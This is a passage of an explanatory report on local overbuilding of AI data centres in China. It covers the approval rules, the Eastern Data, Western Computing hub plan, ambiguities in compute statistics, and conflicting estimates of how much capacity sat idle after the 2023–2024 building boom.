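# Local Overbuilding of AI Data Centres in China and the Limits of Central Control

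## How China plans and counts its computing power

Computing power, or compute (算力), is the capacity of installed chips to perform calculations. Most of it is in data centres, which are buildings that house servers and supply them with electricity, cooling and network connections. China has the world's second-largest stock of compute, after the United States. Its government treats compute as national infrastructure. Hanso (2025) notes in *More Than Meets the AI* that officials have compared it with water in the age of farming and electricity in the age of industry.

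An intelligent computing centre (智算中心) is a data centre equipped with AI chips. In 2023 and 2024, local governments, state firms and speculators built these centres faster than customers appeared, and many stood idle. The central government surveyed the existing centres, restricted new projects and began to link centres into a national network. Despite these restrictions, a new round of local building started in 2026, while usable AI capacity was in short supply.

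### Who approves a data centre

To build a data centre, a company has to file the project, obtain land, pass an energy review and, if it sells services to others, hold a telecom licence. Different offices, most of them local, control these steps, so no single office in Beijing decides whether the company may build.

Filing is the lightest requirement. Under the State Council's 2016 regulation on company investment projects (*企业投资项目核准和备案管理条例*), only projects that involve national security, strategic resources and similar matters need formal approval. For an ordinary data centre, the company only has to notify the authorities through a national online platform before it starts to build. It submits its own details, the project's name, location, size and content, the total investment, and a declaration that the project complies with industrial policy. The filing is complete once the authorities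 receive this information. If a company files nothing or files false information, the authorities first order it to correct this and then fine it 20,000 to 50,000 yuan (roughly $3,000 to $7,000), a very small sum compared with the price of a data centre.

Provinces choose which office receives a project's filing. Guangdong's rules, the Guangdong Development and Reform Commission's *广东省发展改革委关于企业投资项目核准和备案管理的实施细则（试行）*, assign the task to counties and urban districts, and to industrial parks if authorised. The office has little ground for rejecting a project for lack of demand. Under Shanghai's filing rules, the Shanghai Municipal Government's *上海市企业投资项目备案管理办法* (2023), companies make their own decisions about market prospects and funding and bear the risk, and officials may not unlawfully interfere. A city that wants more say over projects has to use measures other than the filing rules. Shanghai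 did this in January 2025 with the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市智算中心建设导则（2025 年版）*, guidelines on the siting, scale, energy use and monitoring of AI computing centres.

City and county governments also grant the right to use state-owned land, and they often offer cheap plots to attract investors.

The energy review has more force. Since June 2023, a national rule from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, has forbidden companies to start construction without one (*固定资产投资项目节能审查办法*, 2023). But the level of government that does the review depends on how much energy the project will use. In Inner Mongolia, which has large data-centre clusters, the regional Development and Reform Commission's *内蒙古自治区固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法* (2025) applies a revised version of the national rule. County offices review projects that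 use 1,000 to 5,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year, prefectures review those that use 5,000 to 10,000 tonnes, and the regional commission reviews larger ones. The NDRC itself reviews projects of 500,000 tonnes or more in fields it regards as key. For a centre running on electricity, 10,000 tonnes is a steady draw of about nine megawatts. The NDRC's threshold is roughly 190 megawatts, because the rules count more coal per unit of electricity for that threshold.

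Beijing can still change what the reviewers look for. In July 2026 the NDRC and the National Energy Administration required developers to plan new data centres together with renewable power projects, according to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026).

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) or its provincial branches issue the telecom licence, which covers the operator and the service. A firm that builds for its own use does not need one. The National Data Administration (NDA), founded in 2023, plans and coordinates the national computing network but grants none of these permissions. A mid-sized centre can therefore go from proposal to operation without a central government decision, except perhaps on the operator's licence.

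Central control also depends on who is building. The three state telecom carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, belong to the central government, which appoints their heads. China Mobile alone spent 37.1 billion yuan on its computing network in 2024, according to a report on the computing economy by MIIT's research institute, CAICT (*算力经济发展研究报告*, 2025). Private cloud companies answer to their shareholders and build where they expect customers. Alibaba announced plans to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI over three years.

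A third kind of builder is the local government financing vehicle, a company through which a local government borrows and invests. Wen and Wang (2025), in *算力风暴*, write that these vehicles moved into computing to help the local economy and to find a new line of business for themselves. Because such a vehicle is legally a company, it files its projects like any other, often with an office of the same government that owns it. Even a county can take part. In Longyou, in Zhejiang province, a county-owned firm began building an AI computing service centre in 2024. Chen (2026), in *Backlash vs boom*, describes a continuing nationwide scramble in which some major cities lose new projects to towns and counties.

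### Binding targets, guidelines and informal instructions

Chinese plans contain both binding targets and aspirations, and the wording shows which is which. A binding target (约束性指标) is a number for which higher officials hold lower ones to account. One example is energy use per unit of economic output. The Chinese government's *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, a July 2024 action plan for greener data centres, uses the term for this measure. Inner Mongolia's rules illustrate what can happen when such targets are missed. If a prefecture falls badly behind on saving energy and carbon, the regional commission can stop accepting its applications for review, and a data centre large enough to need that review cannot then legally begin construction.

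A guideline sets out what the central government wants but carries no penalty. In the same 2024 plan, the ministries set a goal of filling 60% of rack space with servers, and told cities with too many empty racks that "in principle" (原则上) they should not plan large new projects. Officials know that this phrase leaves room for exceptions.

Officials give companies and local offices informal instructions, often called window guidance (窗口指导), by telephone, in meetings or in unpublished notices. These can be as effective as written rules, because the official giving them may also control a firm's next permit or its managers' careers. Outsiders usually learn of them from the press, so their exact terms and dates are hard to establish.

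In October 2023, MIIT and five other central bodies issued a guideline, the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), with a target for 2025 of more than 300 exaflops (EFLOPS, a unit explained below). This is the best-known number in Chinese computing policy. They wanted 35% of that capacity to be "intelligent" compute, meaning it comes from AI chips.

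| Target | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute (EFLOPS) | 220 | 260 | 300 |
| Share from AI chips | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| AI compute this implies (EFLOPS) | 55 | 78 | 105 |
| Intelligent computing centres | 30 | 40 | 50 |

The 300 EFLOPS target is a minimum, so a province can build far too much and still meet it. The count of centres did not limit construction either. By April 2025 developers had built more than 200 AI data centres, most of them small, according to Trivium China's *NDRC probes AI data center boom amid inefficiency concerns* (2025). The plan's one restraint was MIIT's call for closer monitoring of how full data centres were and stronger justification for new projects in areas where less than half the rack space held servers. The plan did not name an office to judge the justification or a consequence for projects that failed.

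### Full racks and busy chips

Three percentages describe how full a data centre is. The rack-up rate (上架率) is the share of rack space that has servers installed. The utilisation rate is the share of installed computing capacity that does paid or useful work over a period. The vacancy rate is the share of leasable space or power that no tenant has taken.

A hypothetical data centre has room for 1,000 racks, the steel cabinets that hold servers. The owner has installed servers in 500 racks, and these servers run 30% of the time, so the rack-up rate is 50% and utilisation is 30%. The centre therefore uses 15% of its designed capacity (50% × 30%). If tenants have leased 600 racks but not yet equipped 100 of them, the vacancy rate is 40%, even though half the racks are empty.

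The choice of measure matters most when officials set a target for it. If the owner fills the other 500 racks with similar servers that nobody uses, the rack-up rate rises to 100% and utilisation falls to 15%, but the centre does the same amount of work as before. A local government under pressure to raise its rack-up rate could therefore satisfy Beijing while wasting more money, since it would have paid for the unused servers too.

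English translations of 上架率 add to the confusion. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology renders it as "availability rate" in its translation of MIIT's plan, while Hanso uses "rack utilisation". Readers can't tell from either phrase whether the machines are switched on.

### Why petaflops do not add up

Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). These operations are additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. A petaflop, which Chinese plans shorten to P, is a thousand trillion of them a second, and an exaflop is 1,000 P. The unit doesn't specify precision, which is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Scientific simulation often needs 64 (FP64), while most AI work needs only 16 (FP16) or fewer, and chips process shorter numbers much faster.

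The same chip has several ratings. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, reaches 19.5 trillion operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic (FP32) and 312 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic (FP16) on its circuits designed for AI. A data centre with 1,000 of them can therefore be listed as 19.5 P or 312 P, depending on which rating is used.

National figures have the same problem. MIIT's plan adds general-purpose, intelligent and supercomputing power into one total without stating a precision. Hanso reads the plan's 300 EFLOPS as FP32, and gives the country's total in September 2024 as 268 EFLOPS at FP32. According to CAICT, AI compute alone stood at 748 EFLOPS six months later, measured at FP16. AI compute is only part of the total, yet this figure is nearly three times as large. Even very fast building would not explain most of that gap, which comes from the switch from FP32 to FP16.

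Whether China met its AI target of 105 EFLOPS can't be settled without knowing which chips are in the stock. Taken at face value, 748 EFLOPS is seven times the target. If every chip had the A100's ratio of 16 to 1 between its two ratings, the same machines would come to about 47 EFLOPS at FP32, less than half the target. With a ratio of 4 to 1, they would come to 187 EFLOPS. *时代的选择，算电协同发展的现实约束与破解之道* (Xiao, 2026) cites a later MIIT figure that puts AI compute above 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, again with no precision stated.

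Local figures are also hard to add up. In Hanso's list of regional totals for 2024, the Zhangjiakou cluster near Beijing has 22.8 EFLOPS at FP32, Ningxia in the north-west has 31 at FP16, and Shaoguan in the south has 50.6 with no precision given. Ningxia's capacity may well be smaller than Zhangjiakou's, despite the larger number. Some capacity may also be counted twice. The Chongqing Municipal Government's draft plan, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案（2025—2027年）*, sets a goal of 110,000 P by 2027, covering all the AI compute that the city's hub dispatches. It also provides for bringing in computing power from Xinjiang, which Xinjiang could count as its own too.

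Two chips with the same rating at the same precision can still differ in memory, in the speed of their links to other chips and in the software that runs on them. Longyou's county service offers more than 100 P in total by connecting to centres in several provinces, which together have over ten types of AI card. This can suit many small customers, but it could not be used to train one large model, because training needs thousands of similar chips that constantly exchange results over very fast connections.

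A general-purpose server is an even poorer substitute. Its main processor, the CPU, has a few dozen cores that can each do many different tasks in sequence. An AI model needs the same multiplication done billions of times at once, and an AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units and very fast memory for this. By MIIT's rule of thumb, 1 EFLOPS equals about 500,000 ordinary server CPUs, each doing 2 trillion operations a second. On paper, 156 of these CPUs match one A100 at FP16. In practice, they would spend much of their time passing data to one another, and software written for AI chips may not run on them. Hanso, citing a Beijing industry association, reports that such mismatches have made some tasks sent to western data centres impossible to compute.

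### What would count as knowledge and direction

Each episode since 2022 raises the questions of what the central government knew at the time about the country's computing stock and whether construction followed its orders.

A published total of computing power is weak evidence that the central government knows what has been built. An inventory that a central agency held before it acted would be much stronger evidence, if it covered all owners and recorded chip type, numerical precision and actual use. The filing platform holds only owners' descriptions of the projects they intend to build and their reports of when construction starts and finishes. The State Council did not ask companies to report their customers or operating hours.

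CAICT, which is close to the officials concerned, wrote in September 2025 that government statisticians had trouble keeping up with new capacity and that the state had long faced an "unclear baseline" (底数不明). It pointed to a new national platform that registers computing power, storage, network capacity and racks in a single ledger. The platform is evidence that Beijing was trying to find out how much computing power the country had, but how much it learned depends on how many owners registered and whether anyone checked their entries. Xiao notes that the annual Government Work Report was still calling for stronger national monitoring of compute in March 2026.

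Central direction is harder to prove. Construction that matches a plan is weak evidence of it, because local governments had their own reasons to build and might have built the same data centres without any plan from MIIT. Better evidence would be builders doing something they would otherwise have avoided, such as cancelling a funded project after an order, moving it further from its customers or buying a chip they thought worse. Even a cancellation may not show control, since the project may have run out of money before the order came.

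How much Beijing knows and controls may differ between total computing capacity and the chips that can do advanced AI work. Officials can count buildings and racks from filings and electricity use, but they need purchase records or an inspection to know what is inside the racks. Advanced chips come from a handful of suppliers, and US export controls have kept many of them scarce in China. Beijing might therefore know less about where those chips are than about where the buildings are, but have more influence over who buys the chips than over who builds the data centres.

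## Eastern Data, Western Computing: the national plan for where to build

Eastern Data, Western Computing (东数西算) is the central government's plan for where China's data centres should go. Most demand for computing comes from east-coast cities, where land and electricity are expensive, so planners wanted to send some of the work inland over fibre-optic cable. Officials compared the project to the canals and power lines that already carry water and electricity across the country.

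The NDRC and three other agencies issued the detailed plan in May 2021, according to *Energy and AI Coordination in the 'Eastern Data Western Computing' Plan* (Stokols, 2025). Work under the plan officially began in February 2022.

### Eight hubs and ten clusters

The planners named eight hub regions and, inside them, ten clusters, which are the districts where the data centres are supposed to stand.

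| Hub | Clusters | Main work assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Services that need a fast response |
| Yangtze River Delta | A zone west of Shanghai; Wuhu | Same |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macau | Shaoguan | Same |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu; Chongqing | Same |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Work that tolerates delay |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Same |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Same |
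| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Same |

China Daily (2022) listed background processing, offline analysis, storage and backup as work for the last four hubs. The first four were to serve users such as telemedicine providers and factories, but even there the government wanted data centres to move gradually out of the big cities.

The list dates from before the AI boom and does not mention AI training, the long computation in which a model learns from data. Training tolerates delay well because nobody is waiting for an answer. Inference, the use of a trained model to answer requests, is more sensitive to delay.

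Network engineers call this delay latency. Hanso reports that a three-year plan for data centres, published in July 2021, set a ceiling of 20 milliseconds, which was still the goal for 2025. Light travels about 200 kilometres through glass fibre in a millisecond, so 20 milliseconds in one direction allows for up to 4,000 kilometres of cable, less if switching equipment adds delay. Every hub is closer to the coast than that. The goal therefore required good, direct cables but did not rule out remote sites.

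Hub status brings investment and better network access, but also obligations. New data centres in the hubs must get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources, according to The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026). In Chinese planning terms, however, the map of hubs was a guideline with incentives, and companies remained free to build in provinces without hubs. A central plan for greener data centres and 5G networks, the *贯彻落实碳达峰碳中和目标要求 推动数据中心和5G等新型基础设施绿色高质量发展实施方案*, lists "government guides, market leads" (政府引导，市场主导) among its principles.

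### Cheap power and its share of the bill

In 2022 about 80% of China's compute was in the east and 70% of its renewable energy was in the west, according to Irene and Nick's article *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Sun Wei, an NDRC official, told China Daily that the project would help the west use its green power close to where it was generated. Cool inland air would also cut the cost of cooling servers, and the NDRC expected money, skilled workers and technology to follow the data into poorer provinces.

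Another reason was that many inland data centres already stood empty. Wang Jiandong, a planner at the State Information Centre, a government research body, told the *China Securities Journal* in June 2022 that filling racks in central and western China was one of the project's starting points (Yang and He, 2022, *“东数西算”算力向西火热挺进*). So at least some central planners knew about the vacancies before the construction boom of 2023. They probably knew less about the equipment. Liu (2021), a researcher at the Japanese bank Mizuho, lists the nine main tasks in the NDRC's plan, which include monitoring energy use but not taking an inventory of chips.

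The economic case depends on electricity's share of a data centre's costs. The NDRC said electricity can account for 70% of operating costs. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts it at about 5% of the total cost over three years for a hypothetical 400-megawatt site with Huawei AI servers. The estimate assumes the site draws 60% of its full power on average and pays 6 US cents per kilowatt-hour.

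| Item | Cost over three years | Share of total | Share of running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $2.4 billion | 35% | – |
| AI servers | $4.2 billion | 60% | – |
| Electricity | $350 million | 5% | 91% |
| Staff | $33 million | 0.5% | 9% |

Both numbers can be right, because the NDRC left out the cost of the building and the chips. Electricity is about nine-tenths of running costs in ChinaTalk's own model, but including the maintenance and network fees it omits would bring that share down towards 70%. Reports from Inner Mongolia are consistent with the NDRC's figure, although they come from people who want to attract investors. A local official quoted in Yuan and Guo's *Inner Mongolia to turn its vast renewable energy into competitive edge* (2026) puts the share at 60 to 70%. China Mobile's AI centre in Hohhot, the regional capital, paid about 290 million yuan for electricity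 in 2025, more than 70% of its operating expenses, according to a city promotional release cited in The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*.

For a company that buys its own AI chips, the 5% figure is the better guide, and it may be too high. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the cost of individual data centres from satellite images and other evidence. Its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 221 megawatts of computing equipment and a capital cost of $8.4 billion. Running all of that equipment continuously for three years at the local price of about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour would use roughly $300 million of electricity, excluding cooling, or between 3% and 4% of the total cost. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives a similar capital cost per megawatt for a site near Hohhot.

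The relevant figure for choosing a site is how much it saves on power. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that cheap power in Ulanqab, a city in the Horinger cluster, can save a one-gigawatt data centre 5 billion yuan (about $740 million) a year. At Epoch AI's prices, a data centre of that size would cost about $38 billion, so three years of savings would be roughly 6% of the cost. The 5 billion yuan also looks high, because it implies that the company would otherwise pay about 0.9 yuan per kilowatt-hour, around twice the national industrial average that ChinaTalk uses.

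Electricity is a larger share of costs for the many data-centre companies that lease out space and power to tenants who bring their own chips. If such a company spread ChinaTalk's construction cost over 15 years, electricity would be about 40% of its annual costs, before interest. Electricity is also a larger share for general-purpose servers and storage, which the planners had in mind in 2021, because this equipment costs far less than AI chips. The NDRC's reasoning was therefore sounder for the data centres of 2021 than for those that companies wanted to build a few years later.

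Companies may also go inland because they can't get enough power elsewhere. A large computing centre takes 8 to 24 months to build, while a substation takes three to five years to plan, approve and build, according to Zhao, Fan and Han in *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*. A developer with expensive chips on order could reasonably prefer a place with spare grid capacity, even if power there were no cheaper.

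### Where the capacity went

CAICT ranked provinces by data-centre capacity in 2025. Irene and Nick list the top ten in order: Hebei, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong. Seven of these are in the east. The list includes only two of the four hubs meant to take delay-tolerant work, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, and omits Gansu and Ningxia.

The ranking is weaker evidence against the plan than it looks. Hebei ranks first, but it surrounds Beijing and contains Zhangjiakou, one of the ten clusters, so its position is consistent with the instruction to move data centres out of the capital. The ranking also doesn't show the size of the gaps between provinces or which are growing fastest.

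Inner Mongolia's computing capacity has since grown quickly, nearly quadrupling in under two years to 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). Petaflop figures depend on the numerical precision used, so electricity use is a better measure of growth. Data centres in Ulanqab used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in all of 2025 and, by Caixin Global's account, 4 billion in the first half of 2026, 85% more than a year earlier. Idle servers use some power, but growth on that scale means companies switched on a great deal of new equipment.

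The Star, citing the energy research firm BloombergNEF, reports that more than half of China's planned data-centre capacity is in the north and north-west. BloombergNEF expects the region to become the country's largest source of computing capacity by 2028.

Progress has been uneven among the western hubs, and *Communications Weekly* (通信产业报), a newspaper under MIIT, named three bottlenecks in March 2026. Irene and Nick summarise them:

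- Some western hubs still consist mainly of general-purpose computing power.
- Many eastern companies refuse to move their work west because of latency.
- The west is short of advanced chips, owing to US export controls, and of people who can run large computing centres.

The first of these no longer applies to Inner Mongolia, where AI chips supplied 297,000 of the 315,000 P that Yuan and Guo report for May 2026. Latency is also a small problem there, since a signal takes only 4 or 5 milliseconds between Ulanqab and Beijing. For companies further away, the obstacles include delay and the price of long-distance lines.

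### Did the plan fail?

Irene and Nick argued in July 2026 that it did. In their view most new capacity went to the outskirts of rich eastern cities, much as it does in other countries, while poorer provinces built for customers who did not come. They blame a mistaken theory of costs, in which cheap electricity counted for too much and skilled labour for too little. A 2021 industry report placed 87.5% of data-centre workers in North, East and South China. (Chinese statistics usually count Inner Mongolia as part of North China, so this is weaker evidence against that hub than against Gansu or Guizhou.)

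The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), puts more weight on competition between local governments. They offered subsidies, cheap rents and tax breaks to attract data centres, and so duplicated one another's projects.

Shaanxi, a north-western province with cheap electricity, was not chosen as a hub, but it built 22 large data centres and three industrial parks for big data anyway, with millions of yuan in subsidies. The Strategist attributes this to the province's hope of becoming a hub in the future. If that is right, the plan influenced construction in a province where the NDRC had asked for none. But the motive is hard to confirm, because Shaanxi's capital, Xi'an, is the largest city in the north-west and has computing needs of its own that could also explain the construction.

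The official goal of more than 60% is for the rack-up rate, the share of rack space in use. The Strategist compares it with utilisation of 20 to 30% in some western data centres, which is a different measure. Hanso cites a Beijing industry association's figures for the rack-up rate, which was only 34 to 41% in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters, well short of the goal. Many western data centres stored data and did little computing, which led some analysts to call the project "Eastern Data, Western Storage" (东数西存).

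Defenders of the plan can argue that critics have misread its aims, because half of the hubs were never remote, as Irene and Nick themselves point out. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported at the launch in *China empowers green, digital future with mega data project* (2022) that four of the eight hubs would be in economically backward regions. For the other four, the planners had asked for new data centres in the cheaper areas around a big city.

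A reader who replied to the article on ChinaTalk went further, writing that "the west" in Chinese economic policy often means less-developed regions in general, and that the aim was to match each kind of work with a suitable place. This fairly describes the plan's text, but it makes failure very hard to detect. Land and power are cheaper almost anywhere outside the largest cities, so nearly every new data centre would count as a success.

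The growth of inland construction since AI demand rose is a stronger reply to the charge that nobody would want inland capacity. Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud told Caixin Global that small groups of AI chips used to stay near the coast, but clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands now go to places like Ulanqab. The western hubs needed work that could tolerate delay, and training turned out to be that work, although the planners had not listed it. This growth does little for Gansu, and it is unclear whether the companies went inland because of the plan.

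### Separating the plan from the market

Several of the clusters were growing before the plan existed. China Telecom began a data centre near Hohhot in 2011, and Guizhou's leaders proposed the Gui'an district the same year. Alibaba opened a large site in Zhangjiakou in 2016. Ulanqab's government began courting the industry in 2013 (Zhang, 2026, *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging*), and Apple signed an agreement to build there in 2018. The planners chose places that companies already liked, so later growth there is weak evidence of the plan's effect.

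Companies' own explanations support this. An employee of UCloud, a cloud company with a data centre in Ulanqab, told Zhang that the company chooses sites based on cooling conditions, energy supply, latency and local industrial support. The employee didn't mention hub status, although the plan may have improved some of these conditions by bringing new cables and power lines.

Comparing similar places inside and outside the plan is more revealing. Datong is in Shanxi, a province that borders Inner Mongolia. Like Ulanqab, it is fairly close to Beijing and has a similar climate, but it isn't in any hub. Chindata, which earns most of its revenue from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, built a very large data centre there, according to Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*. Zhao and colleagues report that Datong's computing industry used more than 6 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025. That was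 well above Ulanqab's 4.3 billion. Cheap power and a nearby city were evidently enough to attract a large industry without hub status.

The best candidate for a place that the plan did change is Qingyang, a remote city in Gansu that the planners added as a new location. Yang and He found seven projects under way there by mid-2022, worth 1.98 billion yuan in total, and a local target of 150,000 new racks by the end of 2023. The state carriers China Mobile and China Telecom were among the first builders. They also led investment in the clusters that Sinocities' *How is China's "Eastern Data Western Compute"(东数西算) developing?* tallied up to May 2024, while Alibaba and Tencent were comparatively minor investors. This suggests that the plan could change where the state carriers built. It had less effect on customers, as Qingyang's empty racks show.

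The clearest proof that the plan changed where a particular data centre was built would be company records showing that the owner preferred a site near Shanghai until the NDRC announced the hubs. A refusal at energy review in Shanghai would be weaker evidence, because energy quotas apply to other industries too and would push data centres inland even without the hubs. BloombergNEF expects these quotas to limit growth in the Yangtze River Delta.

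The government has since given the inland centres another purpose. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) explains that the government's energy plan for 2026 to 2030 treats computing as electricity demand that can absorb surplus wind and solar power. The plan calls for direct connections between computing sites and renewable power stations, which the previous plan did not mention.

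## The building boom of 2023 and 2024 and the idle centres it left

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nine months after work on Eastern Data, Western Computing officially began. Chinese companies hurried to train their own large language models, and investors and local governments hurried to build computing centres for them. By the end of 2024, they had announced more than 500 projects. At least 150 were complete, and many of those had few customers.

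### The rush for chips and sites

Builders bought equipment before they had customers. In Wallstreetcn's *The Hidden World of China's Computing Power* (2025), Hong Rui, co-founder of the computing company Turing New Intelligent Computing, says nobody knew who would eventually use the computing power, so everyone concentrated on buying "cards". This is the Chinese trade's word for AI chips, which come mounted on circuit boards. US export controls had barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to China since October 2022, which made hoarding more attractive. Smugglers brought many of these chips in through Shenzhen. At the peak of the market, an H100, a leading Nvidia chip for training, cost up to 200,000 yuan (about $28,000), according to TechSpot.

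Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* dates the first rise in new projects to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The pace picked up a month later and peaked between late 2023 and early 2024. MIIT published its action plan, with its target of 300 EFLOPS, in October 2023, about half a year after the rise began. The plan therefore can't have started the boom, though it may have prolonged it by giving local officials a national target to cite.

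The count of 500 projects comes from an investigation by the journalist Caiwei Chen for MIT Technology Review, which AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) summarises. It counts announced projects, and projects are easy to announce. China Telecom's research institute counted centres that were complete or under construction and found just over 250 in June 2024, according to Liu's report for China News Service, *智能算力年增速达65% 中国智算中心建设提速* (2024).

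Counts of tenders, the notices in which a buyer invites bids, vary more. Wallstreetcn gives 791 for AI computing centres in the first half of 2024, five times as many as a year earlier. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) gives only 458 for 2024, probably because it counts projects, and one project can involve several notices. Some buyers were very small places. Dong'e, a county in Shandong province, planned a 1.5 billion yuan (about $210 million) computing centre.

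Official statistics reported by Liu put China's AI compute at 76 EFLOPS in June 2024, 65% more than a year earlier. Beijing's plan implied 78 EFLOPS by the end of that year, so capacity was about six months ahead of schedule. MIIT had wanted 40 centres by the end of 2024, but builders had completed or started more than six times as many. Definitions of a "centre" differ, but these figures suggest that builders spread the country's AI chips over far more sites than the ministry intended.

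### What the state spent

In a July 2025 investigation carried by Malay Mail, Reuters reviewed government procurement documents for data centres and found 2.4 billion yuan of state investment in 2023 and 24.7 billion in 2024. It found another 12.4 billion for 2025 up to the time of publication, most of it in Xinjiang, in the far west.

These totals leave out most of the industry. Private companies do not buy through government procurement. China's procurement law covers government bodies and public institutions but not state-owned companies, so much of the buying by telecom carriers and local government financing vehicles is probably missing too. China Mobile's spending on its computing network in 2024 alone was one and a half times Reuters's figure for the whole country. ByteDance reportedly planned to spend 90 billion yuan on AI computing in 2025.

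Procurement documents also don't show whether the purchased equipment arrived, which chips it contained or whether anyone used it. They are good evidence that direct government buying grew about tenfold in a year, but they can't show how much computing power China gained or how much of the cost the state bore.

### How much of it was idle?

Journalists, officials and companies have published several figures for idle capacity, most of them low. The figures measure different things, though people often quote them together as if they confirmed one another.

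The best-known estimate of idle capacity is that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources were unused. MIT Technology Review took this figure from two Chinese technology outlets, 36Kr and Jiazi Guangnian. AIwire repeated it without defining "unused" or giving the number of sites. "Up to 80%" also describes the worst case, so the average could be lower.

A JPMorgan report, *Beyond the Benchmarks*, later mentioned an estimate that as many as 80% of China's data centres might be idle. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) objected that "data centres" include ordinary hosting, cloud and supercomputing sites as well as the new AI centres. If JPMorgan's number came from the same Chinese reports, which seems likely, a claim about new capacity had become one about every data centre in the country. According to a CAICT engineer at a conference covered by Reuters, MIIT had licensed at least 7,000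 computing centres by June 2025, so the difference is large.

Four sources told Reuters that utilisation was around 20 to 30%. The story is about centres backed by local governments, but it does not specify how many of them the sources knew about, or whether they meant rented time, running servers or busy chips. Because the sources work in the same industry, they may also have been repeating one estimate they had heard from someone else.

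The most concrete evidence comes from *Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper under the science ministry, which described a centre of about 1,000 cards in a western city. Guancha repeats its findings. Servers filled less than 50% of the racks and their utilisation was below 30%, so the centre was using less than 15% of the capacity it had room for. It still cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run. This shows how badly a centre could do, but one site isn't enough to estimate a national average.

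AI computing centres supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours in 2025 and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%, according to CAICT figures reported in Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026). A card-hour is one AI chip available for one hour. Guo's *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (2026), a commentary for the business news outlet Yicai, calls 36.8% the actual utilisation rate of the country's AI compute.

That is probably too broad. A year has 8,760 hours, so 3.8 billion card-hours equals about 434,000 chips available all year. CAICT's own total for March 2025, 748 EFLOPS at FP16, would take about 2.4 million A100s, or about 760,000 H100s, which are roughly three times as fast. The card-hour figure therefore seems to cover only part of the national stock, perhaps the chips that owners offer for rent. It may leave out technology companies that use their own chips around the clock, and including them would raise the average.

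People were already citing a national average utilisation rate of about 30% by January 2025. Wallstreetcn quotes Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering as saying that the country used "only 30%" of its computing power, but doesn't explain how this was measured. Some commentators in 2026 gave the average as 32%, and the origin of that figure is unclear. The Wallstreetcn article also reports a rate of 32 to 36%, but this was OpenAI's utilisation when it trained GPT-4.

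The percentage compares the calculations OpenAI's chips completed with the maximum in their specifications. The chips were not idle for two-thirds of that time. Chips in a large training run never reach the maximum because they spend part of each second waiting for data from memory or from other chips. A training centre with every chip rented and running could report 35% on this measure, while an owner who rented out 35% of available hours would be in serious financial trouble.

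In 2026 Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud explained average utilisation of under 30% as the product of two effects. Chips ran at about 60% of their rated speed and were about 50% loaded, and 60% of 50% is 30%. By these figures only about half of the capacity lacked work, although Huxiu describes 70% of it as idle.

| Figure | Source | What it measures | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 80% unused | 36Kr and Jiazi Guangnian, via MIT Technology Review | New computing resources; no definition of "unused" | No number of sites |
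| 20–30% utilisation | Four unnamed Reuters sources | No definition | No number of sites |
| Under 50% and under 30% | *Science and Technology Daily* | Racks with servers; utilisation of those servers | One western centre |
| 36.8% used | CAICT | Card-hours used out of card-hours supplied, 2025 | Probably part of the national stock |
| 30% utilisation | Wu Hequan | No definition | The whole country |

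Very few of these figures can be compared. The two rates from the western centre can, because they describe the same machines. CAICT's 36.8% can serve as a baseline for later years if the institute keeps the same method and group of centres. Reuters's range and the 80% claim would match if "unused" meant unused hours, since 80% idle is 20% utilised, but neither comes with enough detail to check. Together with the local accounts, the figures make it very likely that many of the new centres had little work, but they do not show what share of China's AI chips was idle.

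CAICT confirmed the general picture in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a November report on how industries use AI computing centres. It wrote that workloads varied widely and that centres led by local governments and state-owned platforms in particular needed to become more useful.

### Why the customers did not come

Centres sat idle partly because many builders knew little about AI. TechSpot describes Xiao Li, a former property contractor who moved into AI infrastructure in 2023. Contractors like him could put up a building and buy servers, but a computing centre also needs engineers to connect the chips, replace faulty ones and adapt customers' software. Liu Miao, an industry veteran interviewed by Wallstreetcn, put the average failure rate of newly installed AI equipment at 10 to 20%. After a failure during training, the whole group of chips has to restart from the last saved copy of the model,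 so customers avoid unreliable centres.

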